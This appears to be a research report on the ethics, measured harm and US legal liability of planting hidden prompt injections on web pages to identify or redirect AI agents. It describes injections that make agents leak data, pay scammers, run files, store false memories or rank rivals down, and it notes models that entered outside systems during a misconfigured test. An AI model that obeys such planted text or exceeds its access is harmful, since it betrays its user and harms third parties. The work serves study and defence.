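Developers can mark text so that screen readers skip it, but an agent that relies on the accessibility tree, as screen readers do, would probably miss it too. Agents that read the page's underlying code might still find it. Developers can also begin the instruction by saying that it is meant only for AI systems. A person who hears it then knows to ignore it, though a cautious agent may recognize the trap.

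Whichever method they choose, researchers should not reject someone based on one planted word alone. The 2025 guidance advises treating failed comprehension puzzles as a sign of possible AI use, not proof, and the same should apply to hidden questions.

Screen-reader users can also come across hidden injections on ordinary web pages, where they have no reason to expect a test.

### Is identifying an agent different from turning it against its user?

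There may be no clear line between acceptable detection, which leaves the agent's task alone, and wrongful redirection, which makes the agent disobey. Pasquini and colleagues draw a similar line, saying that their required field alters the agent's task as little as possible and does not subvert it, but they admit that the boundary with prompt injection is fuzzy.

The distinction between making an agent reveal itself and stopping it is useful but incomplete. Making an agent reveal itself can badly hurt its user, who may lose a survey payment or be traced after a break-in. Stopping an agent can be quite mild. If Tracebit's text makes an intruder's agent quit, the intruder loses only access they had no right to.

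A better test is whether whoever plants the instructions has a right to the information or result they are meant to produce. A survey researcher is entitled to know whether a person wrote the answers, but not to read that person's saved profile. The owner of a cloud account is entitled to keep strangers out of it, but that does not give the owner a right to the files on a stranger's computer.

By this test, identifying an agent and stopping it can both be justified if the effect on an innocent agent would be small. That condition is harder to meet when the instruction stops the agent's work. A company's own AI assistant might read the decoy secret while fixing a fault and quit halfway through. Tracebit replies that an assistant looking for one specific secret is unlikely to open the decoy, and that a company can choose text that affects only models it does not use. Choosing the text this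 way would not help a contractor whose agent runs on a different model.

Deliberately running up an agent's bill is harder to defend. The delay may protect the account while its owner responds, but the extra spending penalizes whoever pays for the model. If the agent is running on a stolen account, that person could be another victim.

Hijacking the intruder's machine goes further. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) showed that a malicious server's replies could take control of an AI hacking tool and potentially give access to the system running it. Pasquini and colleagues regard such methods as a form of hacking back. Even if the law excuses hacking back, the moral objection is strong, because the machine may belong to an authorized tester who typed the wrong address or to someone whose computer the attacker had already taken over.

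Decoys that record visitors without instructing them avoid much of this difficulty. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake assets and a fake credential, with no hidden instructions. It also measures how an alarm from the decoy affects a legitimate client on the same system.

The argument from intrusion does not apply to a researcher who plants an injection on a public web page. Agents that visit a Reddit thread or a product page are usually allowed to be there and are doing what their users asked. Those users have broken no rule that would weaken their claim to be left alone. Asking an agent to identify itself might still be defensible, but the researcher would have to justify it by the value of the research and the lack of harm.

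## Who could be harmed, and how likely is it?

A planted injection hijacks an outsider's agent only if several things happen in a row. The agent has to find the page or a copy of it, and the text has to reach the model. The payload has to suit the agent, since an instruction to email a contact does nothing if the agent has no email account. The model then has to follow the instruction, and the resulting action has to have an effect, which it won't if the user declines to approve it or the address in the payload doesn't work.

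Most agents will drop out somewhere along this path. A researcher can estimate how many will not.

### Estimating the number of hijacked sessions

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

*H* = *N* × *m* × *s*

*N* is the number of visits by outsiders' agents, *m* is the share of those visits for which the payload applies, and *s* is the share of those agents that obey. *H* is the expected number of hijacked sessions.

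Suppose a test page receives 400 visits from outsiders' agents. Half of the agents have the email access that the payload needs, so *m* = 0.5. One in ten of those obeys the payload, so *s* = 0.1. The estimate is 400 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 20 hijacked sessions.

The formula leaves out severity, which the researcher should weigh separately. For example, *H* is 20 both when twenty summaries contain an odd word, which is a nuisance, and when twenty login codes are posted in public, which is a security incident.

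The obedience rate *s* is hard to guess because it varies widely between models. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) collected 43 real attacks from the code-hosting site GitHub and replayed them offline against five models that had been given fake tools. The smallest and fastest model, GPT-5.6-luna, carried out all or part of eight attacks (19%), and the other four carried out none. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar split. The security firm Zscaler ran its own agent on 26 models against a scam site that demanded payment for a fake software key, and four models paid.

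Whether a model obeys planted instructions also depends on the user's request. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) found that Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ignored planted instructions by default but obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user had told the models to follow the site's directions.

So *s* is an average over the agents that visit. Suppose a quarter of the 200 relevant visits in the invented example came from a model as weak as GPT-5.6-luna, and the other models never obeyed. Then *s* would be a little under 0.05, and *H* would be about 9. A researcher who tested the payload only on the stronger models would have predicted zero for both.

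### When no outsider's agent seems to obey

A researcher may publish a page, watch for signs of obedience and see none. How reassuring this is depends on the number of visits. If each relevant visit has the same chance *p* of ending in obedience, and the visits are independent, the chance of seeing no obedience in *n* visits is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the silence has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

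*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a page gets 300 visits from AI agents and none follows the injected instruction, the statistical rule of three suggests that the true rate is probably below 1%, but it could easily be 0.5%. At that rate, there would still be about a 22% chance of seeing no hijacked sessions in 300 visits, and the page would hijack around 50 sessions in the next 10,000 such visits.

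The same limit applies to laboratory tests. Four of the models Nakibly and Babo tested followed none of the 43 attacks, but their true rate of following such attacks could still be about 7%. It could be even higher, because eleven of the attacks were copies of the same post and so were not independent tests.

Visits to a live page are often not independent. If three people's scheduled agents each visit 100 times, and every run of the same agent turns out the same way, the 300 visits amount to only three independent tests. Under the exact formula, the upper limit on the rate is then 63%.

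The researcher also needs a way to detect when an agent follows the injected instruction. If the instruction is to open a certain web address, the server at that address records the visit. If it is to change a summary on the user's screen, the researcher gets no record. If the researcher would notice only a fraction *d* of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). For example, the 1% limit becomes 2% if the researcher would notice half of them.

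### Readers that a server log misses

A server log lists only the requests that reach the server, and many agents read a page without sending one. *FP-Agent* (2026) separates AI visitors into crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that build a search index, crawlers that fetch pages for an assistant, and agents that browse for themselves. After a search crawler requests a page once, any number of agents can read an extract from the search index without sending the page's server another request.

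AI companies keep copies as well. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) concludes from measurements of page retrieval that AI search agents reuse pages like a shared cache, in which one stored copy can serve more than one user. A publisher therefore can't predict when a change to a page will reach users, and users can't see how old their answer is.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) reports that many AI chatbots still returned content from test websites a week after researchers took the sites offline. Some had obtained the content through search engines. Others, including Grok, had fetched it themselves while identifying themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a researcher reading the server log could have mistaken their visits for human ones.

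Researchers can confirm that an agent read the live page. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test sites that generated a new identifier for every visit, and told their agents to send it back in a form. An agent that returned the right identifier could not have been using an old copy. But a stranger's agent has no reason to fill in the form, and the method doesn't count the agents that read a copy.

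These gaps tend to make a page look safer than it is. A researcher who counts only logged visits will underestimate *N*. One who counts every crawler as a relevant visit will overestimate *n*, so the rule of three will give too low a limit. The problem is worse on GitHub or Reddit, where the researcher has no server log.

### Harm without a hijacking

An agent that stops an injection by refusing to answer also leaves the user's legitimate task undone. In Nakibly and Babo's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer for 22 of the 43 GitHub posts with attacks. After the researchers removed the hidden text, it returned no answer for six. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were 16 and four. The formula counts none of these refusals, because no agent obeyed the injection.

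A researcher's fake site that is convincing enough to fool AI agents can also mislead people who visit it themselves. The scam site in Zscaler's test was disguised as software documentation, and according to Mascellino it was also meant to cheat human programmers. Other people will see the false content only in an AI system's answer, as could have happened with the invented news stories that Guerra and colleagues published.

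Moderators and maintainers lose time. On GitHub, attackers typically put the hidden payload after a believable bug report or a small correction. Someone on the project, often a volunteer, has to read the report and may try to reproduce the bug. A researcher who disguised a payload the same way would waste that time whether or not any agent followed the hidden instructions. A maintainer who found the hidden text would also need to check whether the project's own agents had leaked anything.

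Telling the maintainer afterwards that it was only research does not undo this work. Nakibly and Babo found six attacks that would have sent data to services that record whatever they receive. Security researchers like to use these services to prove that a payload worked. Nakibly and Babo still classed the six as attacks, because the services can receive real secrets and a victim cannot tell a successful probe from a hostile one.

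An injection that promotes one person or company can also harm their rivals. Zscaler found a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that described the fake to agents as the authoritative site that should rank first. Two models judged it legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. DeBank could have lost customers this way even if it didn't use an agent. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection meant to make a hiring system give one candidate top marks and take points from all the others. If a researcher tried that on a real job board, an applicant might be denied an interview without learning why.

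### Copies that outlast deletion

Taking a page down stops new visits to the original but doesn't remove copies. Khodayari and colleagues looked up their pages in the Internet Archive and could retrieve a version from about three months earlier for 95.4% of them. Someone using an agent to study old pages could encounter an injection years after its author deleted it.

Often nobody deletes the original injection either. About 66% of the pages that the archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then. This figure exaggerates how long a typical injection lasts, because the researchers started with pages where one had survived until October 2025. By January 2026, they could no longer find about a third of the injections in the pages' ordinary HTML elements.

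GitHub posts seem to last longer. When Nakibly and Babo checked on November 10, 2026, 34 of their 43 attacks were still online and intact, some of them many months old. Maintainers had closed several of the affected issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the post. Nakibly and Babo had kept the text of the nine deleted or edited posts, so they could rebuild them for their experiment. They have also published the payloads they collected. A researcher's test text could end up in a similar dataset, separated from any notice that explained it.

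Training data is harder to check. Once a crawler has copied a page for training, deleting the original does not remove it from the dataset or from a model already trained on it. One page among billions may have no noticeable influence, but a page about an invented product may be the only source on that product, so a model that learned anything about it would have learned false information.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so a planted injection could cause harm after the researcher has deleted the page. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names a company as the official emergency booking service, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and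 the assistant recommends the company. This is a threat model, not a recorded incident, and TechRadar notes that the best-known experiment on poisoning an agent's memory got its high success rates under idealized conditions.

The harm these copies can do depends on the payload. An old instruction to add a harmless word stays harmless, but the safety of one to visit a website depends on who owns that website now. In either case, *N* can keep growing after the study ends, so an estimate based on the weeks when the page was online may be too low.

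### How common are injections already?

Researchers who plant injections can argue that the web already contains so many that one more makes no difference. Several teams have measured how common they are.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, then grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections, on 11,722 pages. Their method misses injections with unfamiliar wording or in other languages, so the true number is higher.

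Google also began by searching for phrases typical of prompt injections. Its Gemini model then sorted the matches by intent, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, and Google excluded these matches.

Andrews, who works for the agent-security company Signals Corps, looked only at the page headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 Common Crawl.

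Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for text the site hides from human readers, whatever its wording. They scanned 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, used two AI models to filter the results, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. They confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text written for AI systems. Two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks.

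| Study | Material | Found | Frequency | Pranks and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 injections, plus 3,312 from Censys and Shodan | About 10 per million addresses | No separate count; 598 were traps to expose bots |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages | No total published | Unknown | Mostly apparent experiments or pranks by site authors |
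| Andrews | Headers of 217 million web responses | Injection attempts on 30 sites | Not comparable, because it counts sites | 22 of 30 sites sent pranks |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub items | 43 attacks | About 0.3 per million items | Six attacks showed signs of research; 11 declared tests excluded |

Nakibly and Babo estimate that the open web has about 13 prompt injections per million pages. That figure includes injections found through Censys and Shodan, which were not among the 1.2 billion addresses used to calculate the rate. Counting only the injections found in Common Crawl gives about 10 per million.

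None of these studies reliably measures how much of the total comes from researchers. On GitHub, the 11 declared tests and the six suspicious attacks together make up 17 out of 54, or nearly a third. But some of the six may have been real attacks, and some of the other attacks may have been undeclared research. Forcepoint found a widely distributed injection that looked like a test of which AI systems were vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Either a researcher or a criminal preparing something worse could have planted it.

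If experiments make up a noticeable part of the existing total, researchers are on weak ground in citing that total to excuse another experiment.

### Does a high baseline make one more injection harmless?

A typical agent will rarely encounter an injection, even though the total is in the thousands. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages per million, so an agent that read 1,000 pages at random would have less than a 1% chance of opening one. Agents don't choose pages at random, but the injections in Common Crawl were concentrated on 285 hosts and were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites. A researcher who posts an injection on a popular site like Reddit is putting it where agents are otherwise less likely to find one.

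Prompt injections are far more common in some settings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 résumés and found hidden injections in roughly 1%. More than 90% of these contained no explicit instruction, so the definition is broader than in the web studies. At a 1% rate, a system that screens 100 résumés has about a 63% chance of meeting at least one injection. Its operator already needs defences, and one more injected résumé adds very little to the system's exposure, but that résumé could still push a real applicant down the list.

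A new injection generally adds its own *N* × *m* × *s* to the total, however many others exist. Existing injections could reduce this amount in two ways. Another page might already have hijacked the agent, so the new injection would do less additional damage. This must be rare when so few pages carry injections. Vendors might also have learned to block the common injections, which would lower *s*. But most injections on the web reuse a few crude templates, and a researcher usually wants to test something better. A new attack that gets past existing filters will have a higher *s* than those already on the web.

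The existing injections are also mostly mild. More than half of the 15,387 that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, so a researcher who plants a payload to collect card numbers is adding to a very small group.

Perhaps the strongest evidence for the "already polluted" argument is that little seems to have gone wrong. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that the security organization OWASP still puts prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for applications built on language models, although few incidents have been recorded. This suggests that a typical injection does little harm. It is weaker evidence about well-designed injections, and a user whose agent quietly recommended the wrong product would not have known to report it.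 Khodayari and colleagues also warn that even a low success rate can matter when an injection stays online and many agents read it.

A harmless payload may well be acceptable, whether or not the web already contains thousands of pranks. But with so many injections already online, another demonstration that web pages can carry them teaches very little in late 2026, and researchers can now study thousands of real ones offline. The benefit of a new live placement has therefore shrunk while its potential harm has stayed about the same, so the existing injections are a reason not to plant more.

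## Could it be a computer crime in the United States?

No US court appears to have decided whether planting an indirect prompt injection on a web page violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The nearest cases concern shopping agents, prompts typed into chatbots and floods of email. The few scholars who have written about the question disagree. Under the statute's wording, a harmless instruction on the researcher's own site is very unlikely to be a crime. A page that makes strangers' agents run a program carries a real legal risk, even if the researcher means well.

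### What the statute forbids

The CFAA is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It applies to any "protected computer", a term that covers almost anything connected to the internet, including a laptop running an agent. Five of its offences could be relevant to a planted page.

| Provision | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access | The person obtains information |
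| (a)(4) | Such access, knowingly and with intent to defraud | The access furthers the fraud, and the person obtains something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Damage that the person intended |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization | Damage through recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization | Damage and loss, even without recklessness |

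"Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. "Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating the offence and restoring the system, and includes revenue lost because a service was interrupted.

A first offence under (a)(2)(C) normally carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Intentional damage under (a)(5)(A) can carry up to ten years if it causes $5,000 of loss or affects ten or more computers within a year. An injection that works on every copy of a popular agent could quickly affect ten computers. The statute also punishes attempts, so a person who meant to cause damage could be guilty even if no agent followed the injection.

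Victims can also sue within two years, but most need to show at least $5,000 of loss in a one-year period. Several people's losses can count towards that sum, and a company that hires a security firm to look for malware might reach it alone. These costs matter only if the defendant committed one of the offences.

### Does the author of a page access the reader's computer?

Every offence in the table except (a)(5)(A) requires access. The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Department policy forbade the search, but the sergeant's account allowed it. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular part of it. Someone who is allowed in does not violate this part of the statute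 by having an improper purpose.

A person who writes text on their own site does not enter anyone else's computer. The reader's agent requests the page and brings the text back. Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026) that the planter therefore passes through no gate, while the agent passes through each one with its user's valid credentials. The attack can succeed without anyone technically exceeding their authorized access, which Khanna considers a gap in the law.

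In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) think there is a reasonable case for liability for both direct and indirect injection. Their detailed analysis of indirect injection is more cautious. They consider liability under the access provisions much less likely there, because an innocent user does the accessing without meaning to.

They suggest a way around this difficulty. If someone plants text knowing that a model will be trained on it, a court could treat the innocent party as a mere conduit and the planter as the one who gained access. They call this a novel theory that a court might not accept. Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), gives it some support by punishing a person who wilfully causes someone else to do what would be a crime if the person did it directly. A court would still have to decide whether tricking an agent into opening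 a mailbox amounts to opening it oneself.

The mailbox example also exposes a weakness in Khanna's argument. The planter has no password for the mailbox, so that gate is down. If hidden text makes the agent copy a message and post it where the planter can read it, the planter has obtained information from a mailbox they could not enter themselves.

Albert and colleagues find support in *Van Buren* for two readings of the law. Under the narrower one, a person breaks the law only by entering the forbidden area. They compare a direct prompt to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret, without going in. This reading would protect the author of the injection. Under the broader one, obtaining information from the forbidden area is enough, so the author might not be protected.

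### What Amazon v. Perplexity decided

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered who accesses a website when an agent visits it. Amazon had sued over Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can shop from a user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that permission from Amazon's customers did not replace permission from Amazon.

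The appeals court cancelled that order on August 4. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant is a tool. Comet runs on the user's machine, and only the browser communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back directions, but the judges did not think this alone amounted to entering Amazon's system. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve genuine ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the defendant.

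This reasoning helps someone who plants text. If a company can direct an agent throughout a visit without accessing the site itself, a person who leaves one instruction on a page can make a similar argument. But Perplexity's directions served the user's request, whereas an injection works against it. The judges also left open whether a company could control an agent in a way that gave the company itself access. An injection that takes over an agent would raise the same question about the person who wrote the injection.

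Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, doubts that courts can keep relying on where the software runs, because many agents now run on their provider's servers. Wu would instead ask whom the agent is acting for. A provider would share its user's authorization until it began using the session for its own purposes. The proposal concerns providers, not planted text, but if applied to injections it would favour the victim, because the agent has stopped doing its user's task and is doing the planter's.

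The ruling is narrow. The judges addressed access, the threshold question, but did not address the other elements of the claim, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). They assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and returned the case to the district court. They also said they were not creating a legal regime for agents or deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

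### Is hidden text a command that causes damage?

Section (a)(5)(A) does not require access, so an author who bypassed no access controls could still violate it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the author knowingly caused a transmission of a kind the section covers, and that it caused damage the author intended.

Courts have not settled whether an English sentence can be "information, code, or command" in this sense. In *United States v. Singla* (2023), a federal court in Georgia described the phrase as covering something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something. A prompt injection fits that description well. A judge suggested a narrower reading in *MBTA v. Anderson*, in which Boston's transit authority tried to stop MIT students from giving a talk about riding the subway for free. At a hearing in 2008, the judge suggested that "information" here meant something technical,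 like code, and did not cover a talk to an audience. The parties settled before the judge wrote an opinion, so the case is weak authority. It would help someone who wrote a page for people more than someone who wrote hidden text meant only for software.

It is also unclear who transmits the text. Albert and colleagues say that the innocent user arguably does, since the text is sent only when the user's software requests it. But they cite a 2001 decision, *In re Intuit Privacy Litigation*, in which the court accepted that a company knowingly caused a transmission by placing cookies on visitors' computers. A website sends a cookie only after the visitor's browser requests a page, so a planter could have trouble arguing that the user's request means the planter didn't cause the transmission.

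Damage is easier to assess. Courts have generally held that revealing or copying confidential information is not damage, because the data remain intact and usable. Disrupting a computer system, however, can count as damage. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union's campaign of calls and emails reduced a company's ability to send and receive its own. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces someone's ability to use it.

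By that standard, an injection that deletes files or stops an agent from working could cause damage. One that adds an odd word to a summary probably would not, although a determined plaintiff might argue that it impairs the integrity of information. Albert and colleagues think an effect is more likely to count if it lasts or reaches other users. An instruction that an assistant saves in its memory is therefore riskier than one that changes a single answer.

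The intent requirement protects most researchers, because someone testing whether agents will obey a harmless instruction is not trying to damage anything. But good motives are not a general defence. A researcher who deliberately makes agents delete files intends the deletion, even if the aim is to warn the public.

Albert and colleagues also propose a defence under the First Amendment, which protects speech. US courts treat even source code as speech, and an injection can be an ordinary English sentence. A court might read the CFAA narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Constitution. Albert and colleagues think a charge based on a plain sentence telling an AI system to ignore its instructions would probably restrict too much speech to be constitutional.

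A strong objection to a free-speech defence is that courts give less protection to words that work like a mechanism. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court distinguished instructions that users are to follow mechanically from those they can treat as information or advice. The defence would probably work best for a message that people can also see and think about. Text hidden from every human reader has a much weaker claim to be part of public discussion.

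### Does the comparison with SQL injection hold?

Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that prompt injection can be unauthorized access because it bypasses restrictions that a developer built in. Kilovaty would treat it like SQL injection against databases, which Orin Kerr, a prominent scholar of computer crime, regards as unauthorized and illegal. *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), a longer article by Kilovaty, keeps the conclusion but proposes limiting prosecutions to harmful and dangerous cases.

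Kilovaty writes mainly about people who type prompts into a chatbot to obtain forbidden content. The comparison is reasonable in that case, because the attacker sends text to somebody else's server and gets back something the owner wanted to withhold. But someone who plants an indirect injection sends nothing directly to the victim's system and may get nothing back.

SQL injection also defeats permissions that a database can enforce, whereas a language model, as David C pointed out, has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Kilovaty cites Kerr's view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump", and admits that the distinction is hard to apply to AI. A model's trained preference for its user's instructions looks like a speed bump, since an injection that fails on one model can work on another. An email account's login is a real barrier.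 The comparison with SQL injection is therefore strongest when a prompt injection makes an agent extract something protected by a login, and weakest when it changes only what the agent writes.

Khanna argues for reform by analogy to SQL injection. The Federal Trade Commission expects developers to guard against SQL injection, and Khanna would give companies that deploy agents a similar duty. Khanna would also extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where someone makes an authorized system act outside its user's goals. That could extend the law to thefts from a mailbox, but it would also bring harmless tests closer to being crimes, because adding an unwanted word to a summary is also outside the user's goals.

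Courts have had little opportunity to resolve these arguments. In 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued three competitors over alleged prompt attacks on its product. It dropped its suit against Pathway after another defendant bought that company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025), and it settled with Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). The third suit, against Doximity, was on hold for mediation in July 2026, according to Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. By then OpenEvidence had replaced its trade-secret claim in that case with claims about unauthorized access and unfair business conduct.

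In August 2026, a Connecticut judge punished a litigant who had hidden instructions in his court filings, using white text on a white background to tell any AI that read them to side with him. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the judge took away his right to file electronically, relying on court rules about good faith and the court's inherent authority. The ruling shows that a judge may see hidden text as deceptive even when it fools nobody. The judge did not apply a computer-crime law or address whether a web page can violate the CFAA.

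### Three placements under the statute

#### A harmless string on the researcher's own domain

If the hidden text is only a request for agents to include an odd word in their summaries, the researcher enters nobody's computer and gets no information back, so (a)(2)(C) does not apply. The agent and the computer keep working, so there is hardly any damage for (a)(5) to cover.

A company that noticed the word might still pay someone to investigate. Albert and colleagues sometimes treat such costs as enough for liability under (a)(5)(C), but the text of that offence requires unauthorized access and both damage and loss. The cost of an investigation would not by itself make it a crime to plant a harmless string.

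The legal analysis changes slightly if the string asks the agent to open a special web address so that the researcher can count the agents that follow the instruction, because the researcher then learns something from each visit. Courts interpret "obtaining information" broadly, and merely seeing the information is probably enough. But any website receives much the same details from an ordinary visit, and the researcher still has not entered the visitor's computer.

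#### A post that leads agents to a card form

The Reddit experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to classify. The researchers posted on Reddit, which lets members post, and a breach of its terms is normally a contract matter, not a CFAA crime. The bigger question is whether the researchers commit a crime when a stranger's agent types a card number into the form.

Li and colleagues do not say whether their form discarded the number in the visitor's browser or on their server. The location could decide whether the researcher obtained information, as (a)(2)(C) requires, because a researcher arguably obtains the number only if it reaches their server. A prosecutor would also have to persuade the court that the researcher accessed the stranger's computer through the agent.

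The fraud offence in (a)(4) fits poorly because an honest researcher does not intend to take anyone's money. Disclosure alone generally isn't "damage". A civil plaintiff would also struggle to show the required $5,000 in loss, because cancelling one card rarely costs close to that much. Albert and colleagues add that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* tied "loss" to technological harm, which might exclude some of the costs of a stolen card number.

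The CFAA risk is real but uncertain. A thief who used the same page could still be prosecuted under the federal wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to take money by deception and does not require access to a computer.

#### A page that makes agents run a file

This placement is the most legally dangerous of the three for the researcher. The file is a program, so the question of whether English can be a command doesn't arise. If it runs, it runs on a stranger's computer, which looks far more like entry than putting text on a page does.

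The offence then depends on what the program does. If it sends the computer's name to the researcher, a prosecutor could allege unauthorized access and obtaining information. If it is designed to disable something, (a)(5)(A) fits closely. If it causes damage that wasn't intended and the owner pays for repairs, (a)(5)(C) could apply without proof that the researcher foresaw the problem.

The researcher might reply that the user had allowed the agent to run programs. This argument is stronger if the agent had broad permission than if it had to be tricked past its restrictions. But even a user who gave broad permission gave it for their own task, not for a stranger's experiment.

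A file that only displays a notice, changes nothing and sends nothing back probably wouldn't violate any of these provisions, because it causes no damage and obtains no information. The researcher might still have to explain it to the police.

### What lawyers drew from the 2026 break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had left its own models connected to the internet during tests, and that they had entered three organizations' systems. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says a person who knowingly broke in this way would commit a crime, but the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it.

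Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company might be liable for recklessness under (a)(5)(B) if it deliberately switched off safeguards on a model capable of hacking while leaving it connected to outside networks. They add that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Their theory also has a gap, because recklessness in (a)(5)(B) relates to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A company that believed its model was offline may have been careless about containing it without intending to access anyone's computer. The same applies to a researcher who expects only their own agent to read a page but whose injection affects a stranger's agent.

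Two older cases make the theory more plausible. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court found that owners had adequately alleged intent when a carmaker accessed a vehicle by remote update and caused damage it had not intended. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, so an author can be responsible even when software carries out the later steps.

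But Morris's program entered other computers by itself, while a planted instruction stays on its page until an agent retrieves it. That difference would largely disappear if the researcher instructed agents to post copies of the instruction elsewhere.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, containment measures and approvals before a test, as evidence that they were not reckless. Researchers who plant text could do the same, but the record can also be used against them. For example, a written estimate that 20 strangers' agents will follow the planted instructions is evidence of care if it leads the researcher to make the payload safer, but if they publish the original payload anyway, it is evidence that they knew what would happen.

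### Does the Justice Department promise to leave researchers alone?

Under the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy (2022), federal prosecutors should decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, good-faith security research. The researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. The work must be designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and the results must be used mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* describes this instruction to prosecutors as the first of its kind.

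The policy also rules out charges of exceeding authorized access that rest only on a public website's terms of service. Someone who opens a fictional account on a housing site may break a contract, but federal prosecutors will not charge that as hacking. Prosecutors may treat later visits as unauthorized if the site's owner has expressly told the person to stay out, for example in a cease-and-desist letter.

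Most of the live experiments described in this report had a plausible security purpose, but the requirement to avoid harm is harder to meet. A prompt injection that asks for an odd word should meet it easily. One that gives an instruction to email a user's parent and ask for money probably would not, if the only protection for strangers is that few are likely to find the page.

The definition also fits planted text awkwardly. It begins with "accessing a computer", and a researcher's best defence may be that they accessed only their own computer. A prosecutor who treated the injection as access could easily apply the definition, but it is less clear how it would apply to a charge under (a)(5)(A), which does not depend on access.

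In May 2026 the policy was still in the department's manual, dated May 2022. The following month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. This changes enforcement priorities but not the elements of the offences, and the order's section on criminal enforcement does not withdraw the research policy. A prosecutor might still view someone who hijacks strangers' agents as using AI to access computers illegally.

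Researchers cannot enforce the policy in court, and the department can change it without asking Congress. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also does not affect civil claims under the CFAA. A company or an agent's user can sue even if federal prosecutors decline to bring charges.

The federal policy does not bind state prosecutors either. Most states have computer-crime laws resembling the CFAA, though not all allow private lawsuits, according to Mondaq's *How 2 Tech Statutes Are Being Applied to Agentic AI*. Under the federal policy, federal prosecutors who decline a case should consider whether another jurisdiction could handle it.

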